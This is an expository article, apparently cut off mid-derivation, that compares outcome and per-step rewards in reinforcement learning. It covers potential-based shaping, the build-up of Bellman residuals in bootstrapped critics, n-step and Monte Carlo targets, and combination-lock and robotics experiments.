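# Final outcomes or per-step rewards: does the choice matter when value estimates are approximate?

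## Two ways to state a goal, and why exact values make them equivalent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical scores called rewards. Designers set the agent's goal by choosing what to reward, and they commonly do this in one of two ways. An outcome reward is a single number for the completed sequence of actions, such as 1 if a finished proof is correct and 0 if it is not. A step reward is a number given after each action, such as a mark for every line of the proof. Researchers who work on language models usually call step rewards "process rewards".

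Rewarding the final outcome and rewarding each step are often equivalent, meaning that an agent able to calculate exactly how good every situation is would behave the same way under both. Real agents estimate these values with some error, so two rewards that are equivalent in theory may lead to quite different results in training. The exact case is mathematically simple, and it shows which properties approximation must break for the choice of reward to matter.

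### States, policies and values

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A task of H steps has horizon H. One complete run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of rewards along it is the return. Many authors also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. In tasks of fixed length γ can be 1, as it is in the worked examples here.

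A policy, written π, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives compact versions of the standard definitions. The value V^π(s) is the agent's expected return from state s onwards if it follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage, Q − V, is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy, and its values are written V∗ and Q∗.

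The Bellman equation ties these quantities together:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E is an average over chance. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the value of the state the agent lands in. For the optimal policy, V∗(s′) is the largest Q∗ available in s′. An agent that has the exact Q∗ doesn't need to plan. It only has to take the action with the highest Q∗ in each state, however far off the reward is.

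### The objective, the labels and the training reward

People who argue about outcome and process rewards tend to conflate three questions: where reward occurs in the true objective, which labels the learner receives, and which reward the training algorithm maximises.

A company training a coding agent may have customers who care only whether the finished program works, which makes the objective an outcome. Its data may still contain a reviewer's mark for every edit, so the labels are per-step. Its engineers may train the agent on a different signal, perhaps the score of a second model trained to imitate the reviewers. Any combination of objective, labels and training signal is possible, and each combination can fail in different ways.

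Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the objective from the labels. In the first half of their analysis, the objective is an ordinary sum of H step rewards, but the learner sees only the total for each trajectory, possibly with noise. Later, they also make the objective a nonlinear function of what happened at each step. The data look alike in both cases, but the learning problems differ.

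*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) is about the labels. It defines process supervision as data with a reward recorded after every state and action, and outcome supervision as data with only the total reward. It distinguishes these terms from "process reward model" and "outcome reward model", which name kinds of learned scorer. The distinction is sensible because an engineer can train a step scorer on data without step labels, by choosing the candidate step-reward function whose sums come closest to the recorded totals.

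In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which an agent trains on the task reward R plus extra guidance F but is evaluated only on R. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from replacing R with a substitute, such as a model of human preferences that supplies the whole reward, and from redistributing R over time while preserving its total. With a substitute, there is no general guarantee about the original task unless someone proves a specific link between the two rewards.

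### A task of H right choices

In a small deterministic example, the agent faces H steps and chooses between one right and one wrong action at each.

In the additive version, each right action earns 1/H, so the return is the fraction of steps the agent got right. In the all-or-nothing version, the return is 1 if every action was right and 0 otherwise, as with a proof that fails if any line is false. Ren and Xie call this the all-success outcome and write it as a product of H marks, each 0 or 1, rather than a sum.

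In the additive version, the best attainable future reward with k steps left is V∗ = k/H. The right action beats the wrong one by 1/H at every step, regardless of earlier actions. In the all-or-nothing version, the state must include a flag for whether the agent has already slipped. Before any slip, V∗ = 1, the right action has Q∗ = 1 and the wrong one has Q∗ = 0. After a slip, every value is 0, so neither action is better than the other.

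Choosing right every time is therefore optimal in both versions, but the two versions can score other policies differently. A policy that is right with probability 0.95 at each of 20 steps scores 0.95 in the additive version and about 0.36 in the all-or-nothing version. The two versions can also rank policies in opposite orders. A policy that always makes exactly one mistake in 20 steps scores 0.95 in the additive version and 0 in the all-or-nothing version. A policy that flips a coin at the start and then gets either everything right or everything wrong scores 0.5 in both.

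This disagreement doesn't affect an agent with exact values, because it chooses a policy that is optimal under both rankings. An agent that learns approximately ends up with a suboptimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. In discussing their theorem on optimal policies, Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms may not find the global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies and not only the best ones. Each conversion below takes one version of the task and changes when the reward arrives, while preserving that whole ordering.

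### Paying at the end

Any sum of step rewards can be turned into an outcome reward. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a construction that adds the running total of rewards to the state and gives no reward until the last step, when it gives the whole sum.

The running total is there to keep the process Markov. Suppose two runs of the additive task reach the final step, one with 19 right actions behind it and one with 3. Without the running total both runs are in the same state, yet they are owed very different final payments. With it they are in different states, and the payment depends only on the present. Every trajectory now collects exactly what it collected before, so every policy has the same expected return as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two such processes strictly return-equivalent. (They assume that the running total takes finitely many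 values, or that rounding it finely enough does no harm.)

The conversion increases the number of states. The additive task needs one state per step, so it has 20 when H = 20. The version that gives its reward at the end must also track how many right actions came before, so it has 210. An agent with exact values can get the new value of each state by adding the running total to the old value. The extra states could matter much more to an agent that has to learn each value from data.

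### Potential-based shaping

Designers have historically got into trouble going the other way, from an outcome reward to step rewards. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives the example of a bicycle. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the rider gains 1 per round trip and can earn more by going back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had seen this happen in 1998, with a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

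The remedy of Ng, Harada and Russell is to charge for going back what one pays for going forward. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to each transition the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each move forward, shaping adds 3 to the reward for moving forward and subtracts 3 for moving back. The total reward for a round trip is therefore −2, the same as without shaping.

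The general argument is a telescoping sum. Along a trajectory each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for a trajectory of T steps, where G is the old return and G′ the new one:

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy, so its term shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The term for the final state s_T shrinks to zero in an endless task with discounting, provided Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, as Bahrpeyma notes, this term must not depend on what the agent did, and the standard way to ensure this is to set Φ to 0 at every terminal state. A designer could easily violate this condition in the all-or-nothing task by giving a potential of 2 to the state that follows a wrong final action and 0 to the other end state. The agent would then do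 best to fail at the last step.

Klassen also presents a proof that works directly on the Bellman equation. Start from the equation for Q∗ and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the expectation, add γΦ(s′) to the reward and subtract it again from the future value:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of ( Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q∗ − Φ in place of Q∗, so the optimal values of the shaped task are the original ones minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. The same identity holds for every policy's values, so advantages do not change, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

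The converse also holds, with qualifications that people often drop. Bahrpeyma states that potential-based shaping is the only transition-based addition that preserves optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities, up to rescaling the reward and adding a constant. Other additions can preserve them in particular environments. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two step-reward functions give the same total on every trajectory that can occur, they differ only by potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0 at the starting states, and on transitions the agent can never reach. A complete record of final scores therefore determines the step rewards up to these differences, which don't affect the choice of policy in that environment.

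### From an outcome reward to a verdict on each step

Any potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so we can choose one that gives useful feedback. In the all-or-nothing task, we can use Φ = V∗, which is 1 until the first wrong action, 0 after it, and 0 at the end of the task. A right action before the last step then earns 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and a right final action earns the outcome reward but loses the potential, for a total of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The first wrong action earns 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and every action after it earns 0. This replaces the single reward at the end with immediate feedback on each step, and the only penalty falls on the first error.

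In the additive task, the same method gives 0 for a right action and −1/H for every wrong one, whether or not it is the first. In both tasks, the optimal value of every state after shaping is 0, so the agent can choose the action with the best expected immediate reward and ignore the future. An action's expected shaped reward equals its advantage under the optimal policy, so advantages are a natural candidate for step rewards.

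The catch is that V∗ is the solution to the problem. A designer who already had it would not need to train anything. More realistic is a potential taken from some mediocre policy, for instance one that flips a fair coin at each step. With k steps left and a clean record, this policy succeeds with probability 2^−k. Shaping by that value gives a third set of step rewards for the same task:

| Reward in the all-or-nothing task | Right action, clean record, k steps left | First wrong action, k steps left | Total for a perfect run |
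|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 (1 at the last step) | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped by V∗ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Shaped by the coin-flipper's value | 2^−k | −2^−k | 1 − 2^−H |

All three rows rank every policy identically, but they give a learner very different signals. With H = 20, the coin-flipper's potential gives a reward of about one millionth for a right first action and one half for a right last action, while V∗ gives the same penalty for an error at any step.

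Giving all the reward at the end belongs to the same family. Here the potential Φ is minus the running total of rewards, and 0 at the end of the task. The change in potential cancels the reward at every step before the last, and the last step gives the total. Spreading an outcome over the steps and collecting per-step rewards into an outcome are therefore the same operation with different choices of Φ.

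Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values equal the potential Φ. Shaping by Φ therefore amounts to giving the learner a first guess at the values. Bahrpeyma warns against applying the result too broadly. The two learners behave alike only if their way of choosing actions is unaffected by adding a constant to all the values in a state. Wiewiora's proof also covers only learners that store a separate number for each state and action, so it may not carry over to neural networks, where changing one value changes others.

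### A factor of H to watch for

Results in this field use two reward scales, and mixing them up makes results seem to differ when they don't. On the first scale, each step's reward is at most 1, so the total can reach H. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) calls this the widely adopted assumption, and Ren and Xie use it. On the second, the total is at most 1, as in Jia and colleagues and in both versions of the H-step task above. Dividing every reward and every error by H converts the first scale to the second.

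Suppose a theorem bounds the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy by H²/√n after n trajectories, with step rewards up to 1. On the unit-total scale, the same bound is H/√n. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε therefore requires H⁴/ε² trajectories under the first bound and H²/ε² under the second. For H = 20, these formulas differ by a factor of 400, even though they describe the same learner.

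Even when the total reward is fixed, it can be spread across many steps or concentrated in one. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) distinguishes two assumptions about this. "Reward uniformity" limits each step's reward to 1/H, while "bounded total reward" limits only the sum, so a single step may carry all of it. An outcome reward of 1 satisfies only the second assumption. A theorem that relies on uniformity therefore covers the additive task but not the version that gives its reward at the end, even though the two are equivalent for an agent with exact values. Algorithms from the uniform setting can be adapted to the looser one, but according to *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this usually multiplies the amount of data in the guarantee by some power of H. That extra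 factor is a property of the proofs and may not be a property of the tasks, but it is an early sign that the timing of rewards matters when an agent has to learn.

### When the values are estimates

The shaping theorem holds for any potential Φ, so even a badly wrong potential does not change the optimal policy. The theorem can also hold when the potential changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012, as Bahrpeyma recounts, that the sum still telescopes if each transition uses the potential at departure for the state the agent leaves and the potential at arrival for the state it enters. The cancellation fails if a program later recomputes one of these terms for a stored transition but not the other, which is a realistic mistake in systems that replay old data.

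But these statements are about which policy is best, not how close a learner will come to it. In the additive task with H = 20, the right action is better than the wrong one by 0.05, so a learner will pick the wrong one if its Q is 0.03 too low for the right action and 0.03 too high for the wrong one. In the all-or-nothing task with exact knowledge of V∗, the margin is 1, and errors of that size are harmless. If the learner instead has estimates of the coin-flipper's values, the margin at the first step is about two millionths, and almost any error can hide it. Shaping leaves these margins unchanged because Φ(s) drops out of any comparison between two actions in the same state. It does change the size and form of the function that the learner has to estimate, and how errors enter it.

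An agent usually trains its value estimate for one state on its estimate for the next, so information about the final outcome may pass through many estimates before it reaches an early state. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that along a chain of states with a known final value, the error at any point is exactly the sum of the one-step discrepancies from there to the end. When the values are exact, every discrepancy is 0, and it makes no difference whether the reward comes at each step or only at the last. When the values are only estimates, some of these equivalences may not hold.

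## How errors add up when estimates are trained on other estimates

Most reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a learned estimate of the value function, by bootstrapping. They move the estimate for one state towards a target that contains the critic's own estimate for a later state. In one-step temporal-difference (TD) learning, the target is the reward for a single action plus the critic's value for the next state. The TD loss is the average squared gap between estimates and targets. Engineers can measure this loss during training, but they usually don't know the true values, so they can't measure how far off the critic is. In a long task, a critic can have a tiny TD loss and still be badly wrong about the first state.

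### The error at a state is a sum of residuals

Take a deterministic chain of H steps that results from following one fixed policy, and suppose the critic has the exact value at the end. Write Q_t for the critic's estimate at step t, Q^π_t for the true value and r_t for the reward. The Bellman residual e_t and the value error ε_t are

e_t = Q_t − r_t − Q_{t+1}

ε_t = Q_t − Q^π_t

The true values satisfy Q^π_t = r_t + Q^π_{t+1}. Substituting this into the first line gives e_t = ε_t − ε_{t+1}, so each residual is the amount by which the value error changes over one step. If we add up the residuals from step t to the end, the intermediate errors cancel, and the final error is 0 by assumption:

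ε_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_{H−1}

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu et al.) points out that errors add up this way for any critic at any point in training. If the residual is 0.01 at each of 400 steps, the critic's estimate at the first step is off by 4, even though every estimate is within 0.01 of its target.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for random transitions and discounted rewards. The value error at a state and action is the discount-weighted average residual over the states and actions the policy visits from there, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and an average absolute residual of 1, the average value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100. The range is wide because errors with the same sign at successive steps partly cancel in the residual. For example, a critic that overestimates every value by 1 has a residual of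 only 0.01.

The problem also appears in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on a million transitions from the policy they were evaluating. Minimising the residuals directly produced the smallest residuals, but an iterative TD method produced more accurate values.

### Random and systematic residuals

The sum grows more slowly when the residuals tend to cancel. If they average zero and are only weakly correlated, the sum behaves like a random walk, and the typical error at the start is about √(H × TD loss). A TD loss of 0.0001 corresponds to residuals of about 0.01, so over 400 steps the typical error is about 0.2. If the residuals all have the same sign, the error is about 4. The TD loss is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use it to determine which one applies.

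Systematic residuals arise easily. If a network shrinks all its values slightly towards zero in a task where every reward is negative, each estimate is a little too high compared with its target, and these gaps add up over the whole task. Taking the maximum over several noisy action values has a similar effect, because the largest estimate tends to be one that is too high. Residuals can also partly cancel, and the error then grows more slowly than √H.

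Errors would not add up this way if training reduced every residual to zero, as it can when the critic stores a separate number for each state and action. Xu and colleagues give three reasons why residuals remain when the critic is a neural network: the network can't represent the values perfectly, training stops after a finite time, and the targets usually come from an older copy of the network.

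Discounting limits how much error accumulates, but it also shrinks distant rewards. With γ = 0.995, the random error levels off at roughly what 100 undiscounted steps would produce, and a reward 400 steps away counts for only 13% of its undiscounted value. This shrinkage is a much bigger problem for an outcome reward, which comes entirely at the end, than for rewards spread along the way.

### What moving the reward changes

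The reward does not appear in the sum of residuals. It enters each residual, but shifting it in time need not change any of them. Potential-based shaping adds Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to each reward. If we also subtract Φ(s_t) from the critic's estimate at each state, the new residual is

(Q_t − Φ(s_t)) − (r_t + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) − (Q_{t+1} − Φ(s_{t+1})) = Q_t − r_t − Q_{t+1}

which is the old residual. The value errors are also unchanged. The result of Wiewiora about initial Q-values rests on the same cancellation. Turning an outcome reward into step rewards therefore doesn't by itself make a critic more accurate.

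The important condition is that the critic shifts by exactly Φ. A network that starts from the same random weights under both rewards does not do this and has to learn a different function in each case. If Φ jumps irregularly from state to state, the network must reproduce those jumps, and any part it fails to fit becomes a residual.

At the other extreme, a good choice of step rewards can leave the critic with almost nothing to learn. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that optimally redistributing an outcome reward over the steps makes the expected future reward zero after every step. Each expected step reward is then the difference between two consecutive Q-values of the original task. As with shaping by V∗, choosing these rewards requires knowing the values first.

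The earlier H-step task shows how the placement of reward can change the agent's choice. In its additive version with H = 20, the right action is better by 0.05. Suppose the residuals are unrelated and about 0.01 in size. With a reward at every step, the right and wrong actions lead to the same next state, so any error about the future is the same for both and cancels when they are compared. Only two local residuals remain, and their difference is typically about 0.014, well below 0.05.

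If the agent receives the same total reward only at the end, the state has to include the running total. The right and wrong actions then lead to different states, and the critic may make different errors about each. At the first step, the comparison involves 20 residuals along each branch, and their combined effect is typically about 0.063. This is larger than the true difference of 0.05, so the agent may well choose the wrong action. A critic that included the running total as a separate term would avoid the problem, because the two branches would again share one estimate of the future.

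Reward placement also affects how quickly the critic learns about early states. Suppose its estimates all start at 0 and training updates every transition once per sweep. In the all-or-nothing task with an outcome reward, the first sweep changes the estimates for the last action only, the second for the last two, and so on. The two actions at the first step have equal estimates until the 20th sweep. In the additive task with step rewards, a single sweep gives the right action a higher estimate than the wrong one in every state.

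Even ideal step rewards can fail to help an agent if its Q-values start at the wrong level. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a 25-by-25 grid in which the potential is V∗, so the best actions earn a shaped reward of 0. If all Q-values also start at 0, a best action looks no better than one the agent has never tried. Starting the Q-values slightly below 0 solves this, because the value of the first good action the agent tries immediately rises above the others.

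The scale of the reward matters for similar reasons. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses two rewards for robots that must reach a goal quickly. The first is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. Both favor shorter routes, but with γ = 0.999, the first gives values between 0 and 1, while the second gives values that can approach −1,000. Under the first reward, the values of goals 3,000 and 3,001 steps away differ by only about 0.00005. Park and colleagues found that a classification loss, which can be used when values lie between 0 and 1, generally worked better than ordinary regression. They think this is because it is more sensitive to small differences among low values.

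### Following the data for several steps

One way to reduce the number of residuals is to bootstrap less often. An n-step target adds up n rewards from a recorded trajectory and then adds the critic's estimate. This divides the number of residuals by n, so 400 steps produce 20 residuals when n = 20.

The drawback is that the recorded actions may be worse than those the learned policy would take. The first action causes no error, because Q_t is meant to be the value of that action. Each of the other n − 1 actions adds its advantage to the target, and for a near-optimal policy these advantages are zero or negative. The resulting errors have the same sign, so they don't average out.

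Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate law. Here L is the TD loss for n-step targets and A is the average advantage of the recorded actions:

(typical start-state error)² ≈ (H/n) L + (1 − 1/n)² H² A²

With H = 400 and a TD loss of 0.0001, the law gives:

| Backup length n | Average advantage A | Residual term | Bias term | Typical start-state error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | either value | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.20 |
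| 20 | −0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.1444 | 0.38 |
| 20 | −0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | 0.06 |

Longer targets nearly double the error in one dataset and cut it by about 70% in the other. The break-even point is an average advantage of about −0.0005. Over 400 steps, even an average of −0.001 makes the data-collecting policy's total reward 0.4 lower than the target policy's, while an average of −0.0001 makes it only 0.04 lower.

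The law is rough because it treats the residuals as random and ignores interactions between the two terms. The table also assumes that the TD loss stays the same when n changes. The law's main prediction is qualitative: the best backup length depends on how good the recorded actions are, so no single length suits all data.

Shaping doesn't change advantages, so moving the reward doesn't change the bias term. Changing the objective can, and recordings that are good enough for long targets under one objective can be useless under another. Suppose the recorded policy makes a mistake on 5% of steps in a 400-step task. If the objective is the fraction of right actions, the policy falls short by 0.05 in total, and the bias with n = 20 is about 0.05. If a single mistake makes the whole task fail, the policy almost never succeeds, so its shortfall is about 1 and the bias is about 0.95.

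In offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recordings, an n-step target mixes the recorded policy's actions with the learned policy's future value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that this makes it unclear which policy the critic's values describe.

### The combination lock

Park and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate this way, using an artificial task called a combination lock. It has H states in a row, with two actions available in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the end.

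They compared one-step and 64-step versions of deep Q-learning on locks of length H between 256 and 4,096. For a fair comparison, they gave each method the kind of data that suited it best. The one-step learner's success rate fell faster as the lock grew longer. The two methods had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's Q-values were much further from the truth, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

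This is good evidence that the value error can be large even when the TD error is small, but weaker evidence for a particular growth rate. In a later version of the lock by Xu and colleagues, the one-step learner's error grew about a thousandfold between H = 512 and H = 4,096, even on clean data. Residuals of fixed size would have increased the error only about 3 times if they were random and 8 times if they were systematic. The residuals must also have grown, perhaps partly because a million updates were too few to carry accurate values back along the longest chains.

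The lock also shows that frequent rewards can be uninformative. The agent earns −1 at every step, whether its action is right or wrong. To tell the two actions apart, the agent needs an estimate of how far each leaves it from the end. After i correct steps, the right action has value −(H − i) and the wrong one −(H + 1). At the first state of a 4,096-step lock, the values are −4,096 and −4,097, so the critic must detect a difference of 1, which is tiny relative to the values themselves.

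Shaping by the true value would fix this. Every right action would earn 0, and a wrong one would earn −(i + 1), which is the progress it loses. The agent could then see immediately whether it chose well, which it can't do from the original lock's step rewards.

### Robots and a billion transitions

Park and colleagues then moved to four difficult simulated robotics tasks: arranging eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a large maze. They generated up to one billion transitions per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They also removed some other sources of difficulty, such as by giving the learner the exact state instead of camera images.

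The cleanest comparison is between two versions of the same actor-critic method, one with one-step targets and the other with targets of 25 or 50 steps. With a billion transitions, the longer targets raised the success rate from 16% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 16% to 36% on the larger one. In the maze, with 100 million transitions, it rose from 36% to 91%. Making the network up to 35 times larger did not produce comparable gains across the tasks.

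Longer targets did not always help. With only one million transitions, the one-step version solved the smaller puzzle 17% of the time and the longer-target version never did. Neither version ever solved the eight-cube task, however much data it had. That task needed a hierarchical policy, in which one part chooses intermediate goals and another carries them out. Simple imitation of the data scored 0% on it, while hierarchical imitation reached 27%. Value error is therefore only one of the things that make long tasks hard. A policy also has to represent a complicated mapping from distant goals to immediate actions, and more accurate values don't remove that difficulty.

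### Choosing which targets to lengthen

If some recorded actions are good and others bad, a fixed backup length is a blunt tool. The method of Xu and colleagues makes the decision separately for each recorded action. It first trains a model to imitate the data and samples N alternative actions from it. If the critic rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best alternative, the target continues through that action. Otherwise, it stops there and bootstraps. In symbols, the target Y is

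Y_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) + γc_{t+1}(Y_{t+1} − Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}))

where c is 1 if the recorded action passes the comparison and 0 if it fails. The first two terms are the usual one-step target. The last adds what the rest of the recording contributes beyond the critic's current estimate.

Older methods make a similar correction by comparing how likely the learned policy and the recorded policy are to take each action. The new rule needs only samples, so it can also be used with the many recent robot policies that generate actions but don't provide those probabilities.

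The lock shows why such a rule might help. Xu and colleagues replaced a small fraction of the recorded actions with wrong ones, starting at 0.2%, and the 64-step learner's values diverged at every level of corruption they tried. The error law helps explain this. A wrong action in the lock loses all progress, which is about 2,000 steps on average when H = 4,096, so the average advantage is around −4 even at a corruption rate of 0.2%. The new method cut its targets at the wrong actions, and its error stayed below that of both fixed-length methods at every horizon.

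On six groups of robotics tasks, the method averaged a 74% success rate, compared with 49% for 8-step targets, the best of the fixed-length baselines. Both scores were measured after further practice in the simulator. With recorded data alone, the method averaged 40%. When the comparison was removed and the recordings kept the same, the resulting method had the lowest average of all. On a second set of eight tasks lasting 1,000 to 5,000 steps, a variant that treats 25 actions as one decision scored 82%, against 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. The results on this second set deserve less weight because they come from a single training run per task and method.

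About 77% of the successful targets covered only one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six of the 16 available. With four sampled alternatives, a recorded action that was no different from the samples would pass one time in five, so chance alone would give about 80% one-step targets. The benefit seems to come from which actions pass rather than how far the targets reach. The method's main weakness, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the critic's training targets depend on its own ranking of actions. If that ranking is wrong, the method can extend the wrong targets.

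Several other recent methods avoid a fixed backup length:

- *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps one-step targets and uses longer returns as bounds, with a penalty when an estimate violates them.
- Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, learn values for segments of different lengths and choose which segments to join. Their method outperformed fixed-length alternatives across 50 robotics tasks.
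- *Transitive RL* (2025) splits the problem of reaching a distant goal into two shorter problems, and applies the same idea to each half.
- *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) combines recursive learning with n-step targets. On locks of 256 to 2,048 steps, its Q error grew far more slowly than that of the alternatives.

The last two require a reward for reaching a goal, because they treat a route as two shorter routes joined in the middle. A general outcome reward, such as a grade for a finished essay, can't be split this way. Whether an outcome reward is for reaching a goal can therefore matter as much as when it is given.

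### What a shorter horizon can lose

Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that shortening the horizon can make a task impossible to learn, even with unlimited data and a perfect network. They consider learners that see only fixed-length pieces of each trajectory.

In the first example, the agent's opening move decides whether it will eventually receive 1 or 0, but everything in between looks the same. If a learner sees only pieces of the episode that start after the opening move and end before the reward, it cannot tell which move was better. In another example, the learner cannot tell because its description of the state omits which branch the agent is on.

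In their remaining example, the step rewards are misleading. A greedy action earns 1 at each step, but taking it even once leads to a large penalty at the end. A learner that counts only the rewards within a short window always chooses the greedy action. With 21 greedy steps and a final penalty of 100, it earns −79, while a patient agent earns 0.

The examples are valid, but the first two follow almost directly from hiding the relevant information. They also don't apply straightforwardly to the n-step methods above, although Nidadala and Guthi group these methods with truncated returns. An n-step target ends with an estimate of all later rewards. If the state records whether the agent has been greedy, the critic can learn to predict the coming penalty, and its estimates can carry that penalty back from one segment to the one before.

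Simply cutting off the return removes this link, and the two kinds of reward then fail differently. With an outcome reward, most windows contain no reward, so the learner gets no useful feedback from them. Step rewards provide plenty of feedback, but in the greedy example all of it is misleading.

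## Full returns against bootstrapped targets

A learner can avoid accumulating residuals by not bootstrapping. It waits until the trajectory ends, then trains the estimate for each state on the reward the agent collected from that state onward, which is called the Monte Carlo return. If the policy being evaluated produced the trajectory, this target is unbiased, so its average over many trajectories approaches the true value however poor the critic is. But the target is noisy, because a single return reflects every chance event between the state and the end of the trajectory.

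### Noise and bias in one state

The noise in a full return depends on the objective. If the outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, at p = 0.5. If the return is the sum of H independent step rewards, each with variance σ², its variance is Hσ². With σ = 0.1 and 400 steps, the standard deviation is 2.

In the earlier task of H = 20 right choices, a policy that is right with probability 0.95 at each step has a return with a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the additive version and about 0.48 in the all-or-nothing version. Estimating the starting value with a standard error of 0.01 therefore takes about 24 trajectories in the additive version and about 2,300 in the all-or-nothing version. The timing of the reward does not affect these numbers, so 24 trajectories would still be enough if the additive version gave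 its whole reward at the end.

Bootstrapping reduces the noise but adds the critic's error. Suppose that in the all-or-nothing task the critic's values are 0.05 too high in every state reached without a slip and exact after a slip. The table compares different targets for the first state. The last three columns give the typical error, from bias and noise combined, when a target is averaged over 10, 100 or 1,000 trajectories.

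| Steps before bootstrapping | Noise in one target | Bias | Error, 10 trajectories | Error, 100 trajectories | Error, 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.030 | 0.105 | 0.044 | 0.032 |
| 20 (full return) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.048 | 0.015 |

With 10 trajectories, the one-step target is nearly three times as accurate as the full return, but with 1,000 the full return is about three times as accurate, because more data reduces noise but not bias. The critic's bias is fixed here, whereas in real training it changes as the critic improves.

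### Moving the reward hardly changes a full return

With no discounting and Φ = 0 at the end of the task, potential-based shaping changes every return from state s_t by the same amount, −Φ(s_t), so the noise is unchanged. In the all-or-nothing task shaped by V∗, the return from a state without a slip is 0 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, and its standard deviation at the start is still 0.48. Reward placement therefore barely matters to a learner that uses full returns, except that V − Φ may be easier or harder for a network to fit than V. Step rewards with random errors, such as marks from an inconsistent grader, do add noise.

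A return that stops after k steps depends much more on where the reward is placed. Shaping changes it by Φ(s_{t+k}) − Φ(s_t), and the first term varies with what the agent did. If the return covers only the first five steps of the all-or-nothing task, it is always 0 under an outcome reward, but shaping by V∗ makes it −1 whenever the agent has slipped. Adding a critic's estimate for s_{t+k} removes the difference only if the critic has shifted by exactly Φ.

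### A dial between the two targets

Most algorithms combine targets with different backup lengths. In TD(λ), the target is a weighted average of the one-step, two-step and longer targets, and each extra step multiplies the weight by λ, a number between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target, and λ = 1 gives the full return.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, apply the same averaging to advantages. They use it in policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions with a positive estimated advantage and lower the probability of the others. Their starting point is the TD residual of the critic V:

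δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This is an estimate of the advantage of the action at step t. Adding the next k − 1 residuals, suitably discounted, makes the intermediate values cancel and leaves k rewards plus one later estimate, minus V(s_t). The weighted average over all k simplifies to

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

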